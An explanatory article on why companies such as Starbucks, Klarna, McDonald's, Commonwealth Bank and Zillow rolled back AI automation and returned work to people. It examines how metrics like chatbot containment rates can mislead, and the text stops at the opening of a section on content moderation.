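# Why companies roll back AI automation and hand work back to humans

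## What counts as handing work back from AI to people?

During the 2020s many companies gave artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, screening job applicants, checking social media posts and inspecting cars. Some have since given part or all of that work back to people by rehiring staff, cancelling job cuts or switching the system off. By October 2026 this was common enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", as Bussewitz noted in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (2026), an article for the Associated Press (AP) news agency.

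In September 2025, the coffee chain Starbucks announced an AI app for counting stock in its more than 11,000 company-owned North American stores, Cunningham reported for Reuters in *Starbucks rolls out AI for inventory counting* (2025). Staff held a tablet to the shelves, and the software counted the milk, syrups and other drink ingredients from camera and laser-scanner data. It often confused similar kinds of milk or missed items altogether. Cunningham later reported that Starbucks retired the app in May 2026 and staff went back to counting by hand.

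A rollback, or reversal, is a company's decision to return to people some or all of the work it had given, or decided to give, to an AI system. The definition is about work rather than jobs, so it includes cases like Starbucks, which could roll back its app without rehiring anyone because baristas operated it themselves.

### Five kinds of rollback

Rollbacks differ in what becomes of the system and what becomes of the staff:

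- The company withdraws the system, and people do the work as they did before. Starbucks is an example.
- The company keeps the system and adds people beside it. The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that relying on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. Bussewitz gives the carmaker Ford as another case, with 350 veteran engineers hired or promoted after AI quality-control tools fell short.
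- The company cancels redundancies that it has already announced, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did with 45 customer service jobs, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.
- The company restores human review over decisions that the system had been making alone. A platform that had let software delete posts, and now requires a moderator to confirm each deletion, would fall here.
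- The company drops a planned replacement before it happens.

Human review means a check by a person who has the authority and the time to change the system's decision. A moderator who must approve a deletion every few seconds, or who can only flag mistakes for someone else, does not meet this definition.

The clearest example of a dropped plan comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his deputies drew up Project OT, for "Organisation Transformation", under which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes scenarios that would have shrunk some teams by as much as 60%. Meta planned two waves of layoffs, in May and November. Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave hours before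 the May one, in which Meta laid off 10% of its workforce. Only the November part could count as a rollback, and Meta disputes that. It says that the scenarios always included moving staff to other work, and that it never assumed it would carry out all of them. If so, Meta had considered replacing those workers but had not decided to do it.

Forecasts that companies will drop planned job cuts are easy to confuse with forecasts that they will rehire. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. The Washington Times (2026) reported a later Gartner projection that half of the companies that cut jobs for AI-related reasons will rehire people for similar roles. The proportion is the same in both, but the companies in the earlier forecast keep the staff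 they had planned to cut.

### What is not a rollback

Companies routinely rehire people they have laid off. The workplace data firm Visier examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees return to their former employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). A former employee's return is therefore weak evidence that an AI system failed. Rehiring a laid-off support agent to sell advertising, for example, does not reverse a decision to automate support. A rollback also doesn't require the same people to return. A company that lays off ten support agents and later hires ten strangers to answer the same customers has reversed its decision.

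A failed pilot does not count either, if people kept doing the work throughout. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) defines "abandonment" as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, at any point from early data collection to after deployment, and "non-development" as a decision not to build a proposed system. Abandonment only partly overlaps with rollback. A hospital that tests a triage model alongside its nurses and then shelves it has abandoned an AI system but has no work to hand back, while Klarna handed work back without abandoning its chatbot.

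Press coverage blurs this distinction. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026), a news agency report on research by the company CambrianEdge.ai, states that 18% of organisations have "rolled back or abandoned" AI initiatives. That figure can include both initiatives that never replaced anyone and initiatives that replaced a call centre's staff.

The most confusion arises when a company that uses AI creates jobs of a different kind from those it automated. An article in The Washington Times on firms rehiring workers they had replaced with bots also lists IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta, which had added people "in redefined roles" to help steer their AI services. Quartz (2026) similarly presents IBM's plan to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States as following from the limits of its automated human resources system, although the hiring covers every business unit. Steering a chatbot is new work,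 so it does not count as work handed back. If one employee both supervises the chatbot and answers the customers it cannot help, the distinction is harder to make, and the share of time spent on the old task is the best guide.

### Measures of automated work

Companies usually judge an automated service by rates they compute from their own records, and several of these rates make the service look better than it was for the customer.

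The containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the customer got a solution. If 1,000 people call and 300 reach staff, the containment rate is 70%. The trade publication CX Network uses the same percentage in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* and notes that it includes callers who gave up.

Escalation happens when the AI system passes a case to a person, as when a chatbot transfers a customer who disputes a charge to a billing employee. A high escalation rate need not mean failure. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a guide to its chatbot software, lists three types of escalation: those that follow a business rule the bot's maker set on purpose, those that are unintended, and those the user requests. The software records a session as escalated when it starts a transfer,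 even if the customer never reaches an employee. It can also record a session as resolved by implication when the customer stops replying and the session times out.

A repeat contact is one that a customer makes because the first did not solve the problem, such as a call on Thursday about the refund that a chatbot promised on Monday. *Chatbot containment rate*, a glossary from the software vendor Fini, separates these deferred contacts from silent abandonment, where the customer leaves without getting an answer or asking for help. Systems often log silent abandonment as containment by default.

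A system's containment rate can be much higher than the share of problems it solves. Suppose that, of the 700 contained calls in the example above, 100 callers hung up without an answer and another 150 called again within the week about the same problem. The system then solved at most 450 of the original 1,000 problems, or 45%. If it also contains the 150 repeat calls, its containment rate rises from 70% to about 74% (850 of 1,150 calls). The rate can therefore go up because customers call back about problems the system didn't solve.

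Content moderation needs a different measure. A removal is wrongful, or a false positive, if the post or account broke no rule. For example, a filter might delete a clinic's breast-screening photograph even though the platform's nudity rule allows medical images. A count of all removals can't reveal such errors because it includes both correct and wrongful ones. Finding them requires someone to appeal or a reviewer to check a sample.

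### Four questions for a reported case

It helps to ask of any reported reversal whether AI was doing the work, whether the company removed people because of AI, what exactly it handed back, and who says so.

An AI-attributed job cut is one that the employer explains by AI, even if no AI system was doing the job, which is often the case. Bussewitz notes that the AI-related cuts of 2026 include positions that companies shed to free up money for developing and deploying the technology. A company that refills such a position has changed its budget rather than taken work back from AI. A chief executive's essay in Fortune (2026) is a borderline case. The executive describes laying off and then rehiring an employee called Jonathan, and argues that AI makes experienced people more valuable. But the executive admits to a different mistake from giving Jonathan's tasks to an AI system that failed at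 them, namely chasing a new business model before understanding whether the company's existing skills could evolve with it.

People sometimes dispute whether AI caused job losses, as they did at OFF Radio Kraków, a public station in Poland. About a dozen journalists lost their work there in August 2024, according to AP's *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*. On 21 October the station relaunched with three AI-generated presenters. It dropped them about a week later after a public outcry, and its editor, Marcin Pulit, called the episode an experiment meant to start a debate, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station abandons use of AI 'presenters' following outcry*. Pulit also said that the journalists' contracts would have ended anyway because the station had too few listeners and no money to pay them, according to Brussels Signal (2024). The sequence of events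 makes it look obvious that AI replaced the journalists, and they saw it that way. Pulit's account is self-serving but not absurd, and if it is true, dropping the presenters gave the station no reason to restore the jobs.

Companies often hand back less work than the headlines suggest. Starbucks returned the counting of milk and drink ingredients to its staff, but kept an AI assistant that gives baristas recipes and helps with faulty machines, and a tool that sequences orders (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). Other companies may hand back only the hardest cases, one shift, or one language.

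The source of a claim matters most when the claim is about causes. Starbucks says it ended the app to standardise how its stores count stock. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor of nine years, told Rogelberg that the app was inaccurate at the start and got worse. These accounts are compatible, but only Addison's explains why the company would standardise on the older method. Why Meta cancelled its layoffs remains unknown. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, ties the decision to AI agents that underdelivered. Politis first blames the agents' results and an employee backlash, but ends by reporting that Reuters could not determine what prompted the decision. The weak results and the backlash are both well documented, but it is an inference that they changed Zuckerberg's mind.

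### Why reversals stay quiet

Starbucks launched its counting app with a public announcement, in which its chief technology officer said stores were counting stock eight times more often. It announced the end of the app in a staff newsletter. Cunningham reviewed the newsletter and confirmed it with two employees. The company has since deleted the launch announcement from its website.

Investors are one reason for the difference. A month before the withdrawal, analysts at the research firm Morningstar had named AI inventory tracking among the technologies they expected to improve Starbucks' margins. Santiago Gallino, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Rogelberg that many retailers feel pressure to say they are doing AI-related things before they can show concrete returns. A company that was praised for automating loses some of that credit when it reverses. Lucy Beaumont of SHL,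 a firm that develops employment tests, told Bussewitz that companies "don't always broadcast" their reversals, and suggested that shareholders may have liked the original cuts. SHL has a commercial interest in hiring, and Beaumont offered the shareholder motive only as a "maybe", but it is consistent with what happened at Starbucks.

Companies that cited AI when laying people off also have a legal reason to readvertise the jobs without comment. Lawyers told Corporate Compliance Insights that filling the same roles again invites scrutiny of whether the original explanation was genuine.

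Outsiders therefore brought several of the best-known cases to light. A trade union disclosed the reversal at Commonwealth Bank, and Reuters uncovered the ones at Starbucks and Meta from internal documents and staff. Klarna and Ford spoke about theirs themselves. Both had kept their AI systems and added people alongside them, which a company can present as an improvement. Ford's spokesperson called AI and experienced engineers "a powerful combination". These are only five cases, but they suggest that the public record over-represents companies that added people and under-represents those that withdrew a system or dropped a plan, since a dropped plan that nobody leaks never enters the record.

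Press coverage also overcounts reversals by including ordinary rehiring and new kinds of jobs. The Washington Times reports that the United States has no reliable national count of workers who lost their jobs to chatbots and later got them back, because employers fold AI layoffs into wider restructurings. The real number of reversals could be higher or lower than the published number.

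## What happened when companies automated customer service?

People cite Klarna both as a model of automated customer service and as a warning against it. In a 2024 podcast interview, Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm with shares in Klarna, told Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, that he had become a "poster child" for putting AI into production (Sequoia Capital, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*). By November 2025 Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was calling the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", the trade publication CX Dive (2025) reported. Klarna was still using the same chatbot that Grady had praised.

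### How Klarna automated its support

Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that he tried ChatGPT in November 2022 and soon flew to San Francisco to volunteer Klarna as a test customer for OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. Klarna's staff first used the technology on payment disputes. In a typical dispute, a shopper says a parcel never came, the merchant says it was shipped, and Klarna has to decide who bears the cost. The team built a tool that looked up the relevant documents and gave them to the language model along with the question, but an employee still made the decision. The team showed a working version within two months and, about two months later, had cleared a backlog that had always existed.

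Klarna then let the software answer customers directly, on the condition that they be at least as satisfied as they were with human agents. In a few thousand early conversations, a bug kept the chatbot from making clear that it was an AI, so Klarna could see how customers responded when they had no reason to distrust it. Siemiatkowski said the chatbot did very well. The bug removed one source of bias, customers' dislike of bots, but Klarna was still evaluating its own chatbot.

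Klarna also stopped hiring. In December 2024 it disclosed that it had hired nobody for a year, according to Ivanova's Fortune article *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025). The company shrank largely by not replacing people who left. At the end of 2025 its headcount was 49% lower than three years earlier, according to its *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. That figure covers the whole company and is a poor measure of changes in customer service, because outside contractors did most of that work.

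### The claims of 2024

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its chatbot had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and that the time to resolve a query had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2.

Many people assumed the 700 were dismissed employees. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that they were contractors at outside firms, which had plenty of other clients to assign them to, and that as far as he knew nobody had lost a job. He estimated that Klarna gained about $40 million a year. Leggett says that Klarna laid off service staff who had institutional knowledge. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a contractor who moves to another client keeps a job but takes their knowledge of Klarna's customers with them.

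The figure of 700 agents is plausible only if each agent handled about four chats at once, or if the chatbot's chats were much quicker than average. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 people. That is nearly four times a full-time month. Siemiatkowski said that agents commonly had several chats open.

This habit also explains much of the fall in resolution time. Siemiatkowski, who gave the earlier average as 14 minutes rather than 11, said customers had to wait while the agent typed to someone else, whereas the chatbot replied at once. He called this the biggest improvement. Faster replies help customers with simple questions, but a two-minute chat can still end with a wrong or useless answer.

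Some of the remaining third of chats involved problems the software could have handled. Siemiatkowski said the most common reason customers did not use the chatbot was that they began by typing "Agent". He blamed years of bad chatbots at other companies and expected people to change their minds. He also said that the chatbot did not yet resolve many complex queries well, and that human agents would remain for some time. But when the interviewers asked whether the new service was consistently worse in any respect, he said it was not.

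Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the chatbot and found that it recited Klarna's help documents and quickly passed him to a person, according to Ivanova. He praised it for not making things up, but described it as basically a filter in front of customer support. This was one person's test, and it doesn't contradict Klarna's numbers, because a chatbot that recites help pages can handle most chats if most customers ask things those pages already answer.

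### What changed in May 2025

In February 2025, Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs people do. The same month, he wrote on X that nothing would be as valuable as humans in a world of AI (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*).

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He said Klarna would invest in human support and that customers would always be able to reach a person if they wanted one. The interview made Klarna a well-known example of a company reversing course on AI automation.

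The new agents would work remotely and choose their own hours, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". Klarna wanted to recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs, spokesperson Clare Nordstrom told CX Dive (2025), and Siemiatkowski thought some of its keener customers might apply. Pay started at 400 Swedish kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. At the time of the interview, the pilot had only two agents, both freelance.

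Klarna disputed that it had changed course. A spokesperson told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first". The company would continue not to replace employees who left, with the freelance agents as the only exception. Nordstrom described the change as the next stage of the same strategy, combining the speed of AI with the empathy of people.

### How much work did Klarna hand back?

Klarna kept its chatbot and added human agents alongside it, but it is a weak example of this kind of rollback because there is little sign that any work moved from the chatbot back to people. The chatbot handled two-thirds of enquiries in its first month, and Klarna spokesperson Clare Nordstrom gave the same share in May 2025. Six months later, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700.

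Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna also wanted the new agents to replace the thousands it used through outside firms. Fisher therefore reads the change partly as a move from outsourced to in-house staff, perhaps for financial reasons. Replacing a contractor with a freelancer does not roll back automation, since a person answers the chat either way.

Klarna did change direction. It had been running customer service mainly to cut costs, with no hiring, and it then began to recruit and promised that every customer could reach a person. Because of that promise, people probably handle some chats that the software would otherwise have kept, though Klarna has not said how many. Headlines saying that the company fired 700 people, regretted it and hired them back are wrong on nearly every point.

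### Satisfaction figures and "lower quality"

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive admitted that quality had dropped, which is hard to reconcile with what the company had published. Klarna had claimed that satisfaction held steady after the chatbot arrived. Nordstrom said that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat issues is more telling, because a chatbot that got rid of customers without solving their problems would tend to increase repeat contacts.

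The scores probably did not worsen after Klarna published them, though Fisher suggests they might have. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, which covers the months just before the interview, Klarna still claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction", according to CX Dive.

Fisher's other suggestion, that quality fell on some measure Klarna did not publish, is more promising. Leggett said customers complained that answers were generic and that the chatbot could not handle complicated questions. If most customers ask simple questions and get quick answers, the average score can stay level while a minority with difficult problems get much worse service.

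Siemiatkowski may also have been talking about the quality of Klarna's human support. Immediately after the remark about quality, he spoke of investing in human support, and he planned to replace the outsourced agents. If so, Klarna had spent too little on human support, and the chatbot's scores could still be accurate. Most coverage took him to mean the chatbot. His words allow either reading, and he may have meant both.

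Later figures have not settled whether Klarna's chatbot serves customers as well as human agents do. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, the company described satisfaction with the two as "on-par", but they were not answering the same questions. The chatbot gets more of the easy ones, which should raise its score, while human agents get the hard ones and the customers the chatbot has already annoyed, which should lower theirs. Equal scores could therefore mean that the chatbot does worse than a person would on the same question. Comparing scores for each type of question would show whether this is so.

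### Klarna's latest figures

The most recent figures for the chatbot come from November 2025, when Siemiatkowski told investors that it did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) give no figures for the chatbot and credit "AI-enabled productivity gains" only in general terms.

Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, that cost had risen to $53 million from $44 million the year before (Klarna, 2025). The claimed savings could still be real, because Klarna measures them against what it would have paid people to do the same work, and it was growing fast. Revenue rose 27% in the second quarter of 2026, so the share spent on service and operations fell from 6.2% to 5.6%. But the number of active customers rose only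 8%, so the cost per active customer rose slightly, from about 46 to 48 cents.

Neither calculation isolates the chatbot's effect. The cost item also includes operations, and customers who now use a Klarna card or savings account probably have more to ask about than those who only pay for purchases in installments. The figures are consistent with a chatbot that holds costs down as the company grows. They don't show human support becoming a large new expense, which fits the small scale of the pilot.

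Leggett wonders whether the savings were partly meant to impress investors. Klarna was preparing to sell its shares to the public, which it did in September 2025, and investors like companies that cut costs with AI. The timing is her only evidence, but the possibility is a reason to treat Klarna's own numbers with care, since most of them were intended for investors.

### Voice ordering at drive-throughs

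McDonald's and Taco Bell tried to automate drive-through ordering, a simpler conversation in which a customer reads items off a menu and someone enters them into the till. The software has to handle engine noise, passengers and people who change their minds, and customers find mistakes in the bag a few minutes later.

McDonald's worked with IBM on a system that took spoken orders, and tested it for three years. In June 2024, when more than 100 of its American restaurants were using the system, McDonald's told franchisees that it was ending the partnership and that they should switch the system off by late July. Ivanova writes that the system mistakenly tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets.

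An employee would have questioned both orders. The system may well have recognized some of the words correctly, but it lacked an employee's sense of what people are likely to want. A rule that flags absurd quantities would catch the nugget order, but rules for every odd combination are harder to write because some customers really do order odd things. The two mistakes became well known because they were funny, and they don't show how often the system got ordinary orders wrong.

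McDonald's withdrawal of the system was a rollback, even though the company called it a test, because the software had been taking real orders and employees took them again once it was gone. McDonald's told franchisees that it still expected voice ordering to be part of its restaurants' future, so it rejected only this system and this partnership.

Taco Bell went further with voice AI before it hesitated. By August 2025 the system was in more than 500 drive-throughs and had processed about two million orders. Customers had posted videos of it failing. In one, a man ordered 18,000 cups of water, apparently to make the system transfer him to an employee. In another, the system kept asking a customer what he wanted to drink after he had already told it.

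The water order was a prank that a person could have laughed off. The repeated question was a more ordinary failure, in which the software lost track of what the customer had just said. Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that month that the company was reconsidering where to use the technology. He said a person might do better at a very busy restaurant with a long queue, and that the company would advise restaurants on when to use the system and when to step in.

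A restaurant that turns the system off for the dinner rush and on again afterwards has only partly withdrawn it, handing a few hours' work a day back to staff. But restaurants would most like to save labour during those hours, so a system that works only in quiet periods is worth less than its share of orders suggests. Neither chain had to rehire anyone to change its plans, and neither did Starbucks.

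### Salesforce's support cuts

Salesforce, an American company that sells customer-management software, has made a far larger cut to its support staff than Klarna did, and the evidence that it has reversed the cut is weak. In a 2025 podcast interview, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI agents had let him reduce the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The agents were by then handling about half of customer conversations.

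Salesforce cut at least some of these 4,000 posts without dismissing anyone. It said that support cases had fallen and that it no longer needed to fill support engineers' jobs when they became vacant. It also said that it had moved hundreds of support employees into sales, professional services and other work. It is not clear from either statement how many of the rest left by choice and how many Salesforce laid off.

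Salesforce sells the same kind of AI agents, under the name Agentforce, and its own support desk serves as an advertisement for them. Benioff therefore has a reason to credit the software with as much of the reduction in support staff as possible, and the company has a strong reason to keep quiet if it ever has to rebuild the team.

The Washington Times reported that Salesforce was among the companies adding people to guide their AI services, but it gave no figure and named no source. Even if the report is right, those people have not taken back the work of answering customers.

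Other hiring at Salesforce can just as easily be mistaken for a reversal. In December 2024 the company said it would hire about 2,000 people to sell its AI products. Those jobs exist because of the software, and a support engineer who moves into one has not gone back to support. Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, reversed its plan to give work to a voice bot, and people kept that work.

Salesforce is therefore one of the companies that automated and did not reverse, at least until it or its staff report that support jobs have come back. That does not prove the automation worked well for customers. Benioff's numbers cover how many people Salesforce employs in support and how many conversations its agents handle, but not how many customers had their problem solved. Klarna's 2024 figures also left this out.

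## What happened in banking and home buying?

In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, cancelled 45 job cuts attributed to AI, about a month after announcing them, and said publicly that it had made an error. The events are well documented, but it is still unclear whether the AI system failed.

### The voice bot and the 45 jobs

In June 2025 the bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot worked out what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when needed, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also verified callers' identities and handled balance checks, according to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*, which relied on an Australian Financial Review (AFR) report.

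In late July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it was making 45 customer service staff redundant, but it gave no number publicly. *CBA to axe call centre jobs in AI fuelled reductions* (O'Neill, 2025) reports that the union put the total at 90 jobs, including 45 in direct banking, the bank's phone service. The bank later reversed only the 45 direct banking cuts, and it is unclear what happened to the other 45 jobs.

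The bank said that automating simple queries let its staff concentrate on complex ones, and that "some roles and work can change" because of its investment in technology. It promised to look for other positions for the people affected and pointed to about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division. MPA reported that this was apparently the first time the bank had openly cut jobs because of AI. The 45 jobs were only about 1.5% of its roughly 3,000 call-centre jobs, so the announcement mattered mainly as a sign of what might follow.

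### Did the bot reduce calls?

The bank claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to both the AFR and the Finance Sector Union. Staff told the union this was "an outright lie", according to *WIN*, a union notice to members. They said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union says the bank kept refusing to disclose its call volumes. In August, the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace relations tribunal.

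The bot could have taken some calls from staff even as their total rose. Suppose staff were answering 50,000 calls a week. If the bot took over 2,000 of them and customers then began making 4,000 more, staff would be answering 52,000. A manager who looked only at the bot's results would conclude that the bank needed fewer staff, while they were in fact working overtime.

Even if the bank's figure was right, 2,000 calls a week are too few to account for 45 jobs. Forty-five full-time employees on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes per call. If they spent only half their time talking to customers, each call would still have to last over 25 minutes, far longer than a balance check. The bot may also have saved time on the calls it passed on, because verifying callers in advance shortens those calls. If that doesn't explain the gap, the bank must have expected the bot to take over many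 more calls, or had other reasons for the cuts.

The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of "using AI as a cover for slashing secure jobs". Blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes is known as AI-washing. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, it emerged earlier in 2025 that the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, months after dismissing hundreds of Australian workers. This helps explain the union's distrust, but it is not evidence that the bank meant to move these 45 jobs abroad.

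### What the bank admitted

The bank reversed its decision on 21 August 2025, after a three-week review, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. A spokesperson said the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. The bank apologised to the 45 employees, who could keep their current roles, move to other jobs at the bank, or leave with a redundancy payment. It also said it was reviewing its internal processes.

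The bank's statement leaves out call volumes. The union says management also admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an AFR report that the bank had to concede that calls had risen. But Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* attributes both the 2,000-call claim and its rebuttal to the union.

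The union's version is plausible, because a staffing assessment could easily overlook rising demand. But the union was in a legal dispute with the bank and is the only named source for this admission. Even if its account is accurate, the bank admitted only that it had misjudged future demand for its phone service, not that the 2,000 figure was false.

GovTech went further than either side, reporting that the bank had to ask laid-off employees to return because the AI "wasn't up to the task". The bank did not say that the bot had failed, and its statement included no plan to withdraw it. Its offer to let people continue in their current roles also suggests that most had not yet left, so this was a cancelled redundancy rather than a rehiring.

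The reversal may not have restored all 45 jobs as they were. ITPro reports that Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years, chose not to return. At the bank's 2025 annual general meeting, she said the bank had offered some people different jobs from the ones they had lost, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake."

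Sullivan's case doesn't fit the usual account, because more phone calls would not have made the bank need her work again. She had spent the previous few years writing scripts and testing responses for a chatbot called Bumblebee, and had expected the bank to move her elsewhere when that work ended.

### AI and jobs at the bank since the reversal

The bank has continued to expand its use of AI in customer service. In 2026 it was preparing to extend an AI agent beyond its retail division, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The agent connects customers to appropriate support, which is similar to what the voice bot did on the phone line.

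Commonwealth Bank also cut about 300 more jobs early in 2026, mostly in technology, and announced plans to cut another 176 technology and engineering roles in July and 172 technology roles in September, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The union counts more than 1,000 cuts for the year. The bank says over 500 of the people affected moved into other roles, and it has announced an A$90 million programme to help staff build new skills.

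AI is not the stated reason for all of these cuts. The bank called the September cuts part of "structural and operational" changes. In July the union accused the bank of readvertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. The published totals do not list call-centre jobs separately, so they can't show whether the bank has since reduced the team it spared in 2025.

The bank has now broken every role into its component tasks and the skills they require, according to *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, an essay by a consultant (Neely, 2026). Such a map would distinguish verifying a caller, which the voice bot could do, from sorting out a disputed payment. It would not predict call volumes, which the union says the bank misjudged.

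A parliamentary committee arranged two days of hearings in November 2026 with the heads of Australia's four largest banks, and job cuts were expected to take up much of the time, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The committee's chair, Ed Husic, criticised the banks for sending Australian work offshore while making healthy profits. He also criticised the way big business uses AI.

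### How Zillow used a pricing model to buy homes

Commonwealth Bank could correct its mistake cheaply because it still had the staff. The American property website Zillow could not, because it already owned thousands of homes when it discovered errors in its price forecasts in 2021.

Zillow is known for its property listings and for the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, an "iBuying" business that bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. Zillow wanted to earn money as a middleman rather than by betting on house prices, but it owned each home for months, so its profit still depended on how prices changed in that time.

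Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, explained on an earnings call that the company had to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later to decide what to pay for it (Zillow, 2021). The company tested its approach on historical data and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold.

That target left little room for error. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 today and the model forecasts a sale price of $424,000 in five months. If renovation, selling and other costs come to $24,000, Zillow can pay $400,000 and break even. But if the home sells for only $404,000, Zillow loses $20,000, or about 5% of the sale price, even though the model valued the home correctly on the day of purchase and prices have since gone up.

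### How forecast errors became losses

Zillow's forecasts were wrong in both directions in 2021. Early in the year, prices rose faster than its models predicted, so it resold homes for more than it had expected. In the second quarter, its return on the homes it sold was 5.76%, well above the target range. Zillow had already decided, based on its first-quarter results, to buy homes faster. Prices then rose much more slowly, and the company found it had agreed to pay more for homes than it could recover. It expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes it would sell in the fourth quarter.

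Zillow therefore bought the most homes when its forecasts were too high. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The value of its unsold homes rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion in September 2021, according to its balance sheet.

A shortage of renovation workers and Zillow's overestimate of how quickly it could expand made the problem worse. They delayed repairs and resales, which gave prices more time to move away from the forecast. Zillow announced the backlog two weeks before it decided to close the business.

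Sellers' choices may have added to the losses. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. An owner who knows about a damp basement is more likely to accept an offer that doesn't account for it, so overestimates will tend to be more common among accepted offers than rejected ones. Any company that buys at a modelled price faces this problem, but how much it cost Zillow is unknown.

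On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it did not yet own. Most of these were already under contract, so Zillow could not avoid the losses by switching off the model.

### Why Zillow closed the business

Barton told investors that Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events such as the pandemic, adjusted its models and carried on. He thought it could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But Zillow Offers could make consistent profits only if it became much larger, and Barton said that at 10 or 20 times its size it would put an unacceptable amount of capital at risk. A bad enough forecast could then endanger the whole company.

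Barton and the finance chief, Allen Parker, explained the decision in a letter to shareholders, according to WRAL TechWire. In another shareholder letter, from April 2022, Zillow (2022) gave four reasons for not expanding the business further: it was too risky, made earnings and operations too volatile, offered too little return on the money invested, and served too few customers.

Barton had an interest in blaming an unpredictable market rather than his company's choices. The pandemic did make prices unusually hard to forecast, but Zillow chose to speed up its buying after its models had failed to keep up with the market. The closure then went better than Zillow had projected. In February 2022 it told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better financial terms.

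### Why the closure was not a rollback

Zillow stopped buying homes instead of handing the pricing back to people. It also announced that it would cut about 25% of its more than 6,400 staff, or roughly 1,600 jobs.

Zillow also had no earlier arrangement to return to, because Zillow Offers was a new business. If Zillow had kept buying homes but required an experienced valuer to approve every offer, it might have avoided some of the overpriced purchases. But it would still have needed to forecast prices months ahead, which people also find difficult, and to risk billions of dollars on those forecasts.

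Zillow also kept its automated valuation tool, the Zestimate, and Barton told investors that improving it was fundamental to attracting people to the website. A 5% overestimate misleads someone browsing the site, but it cost Zillow $20,000 when the company made an offer on a $400,000 home.

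## What happened when platforms automated content moderation?

Errors in content moderation are harder to count than Zillow's home-pricing errors, which cost the company money and showed up as losses within months. When a social media platform wrongly deletes a post, most of the harm falls on the person who posted it, and the platform may never find out. Most of the evidence comes from YouTube and Meta. YouTube let software decide far more removals in 2020, then gave those decisions back to its reviewers. Meta is replacing reviewers with AI in 2026 and has kept going despite a series of public mistakes.

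### How platforms divide the work

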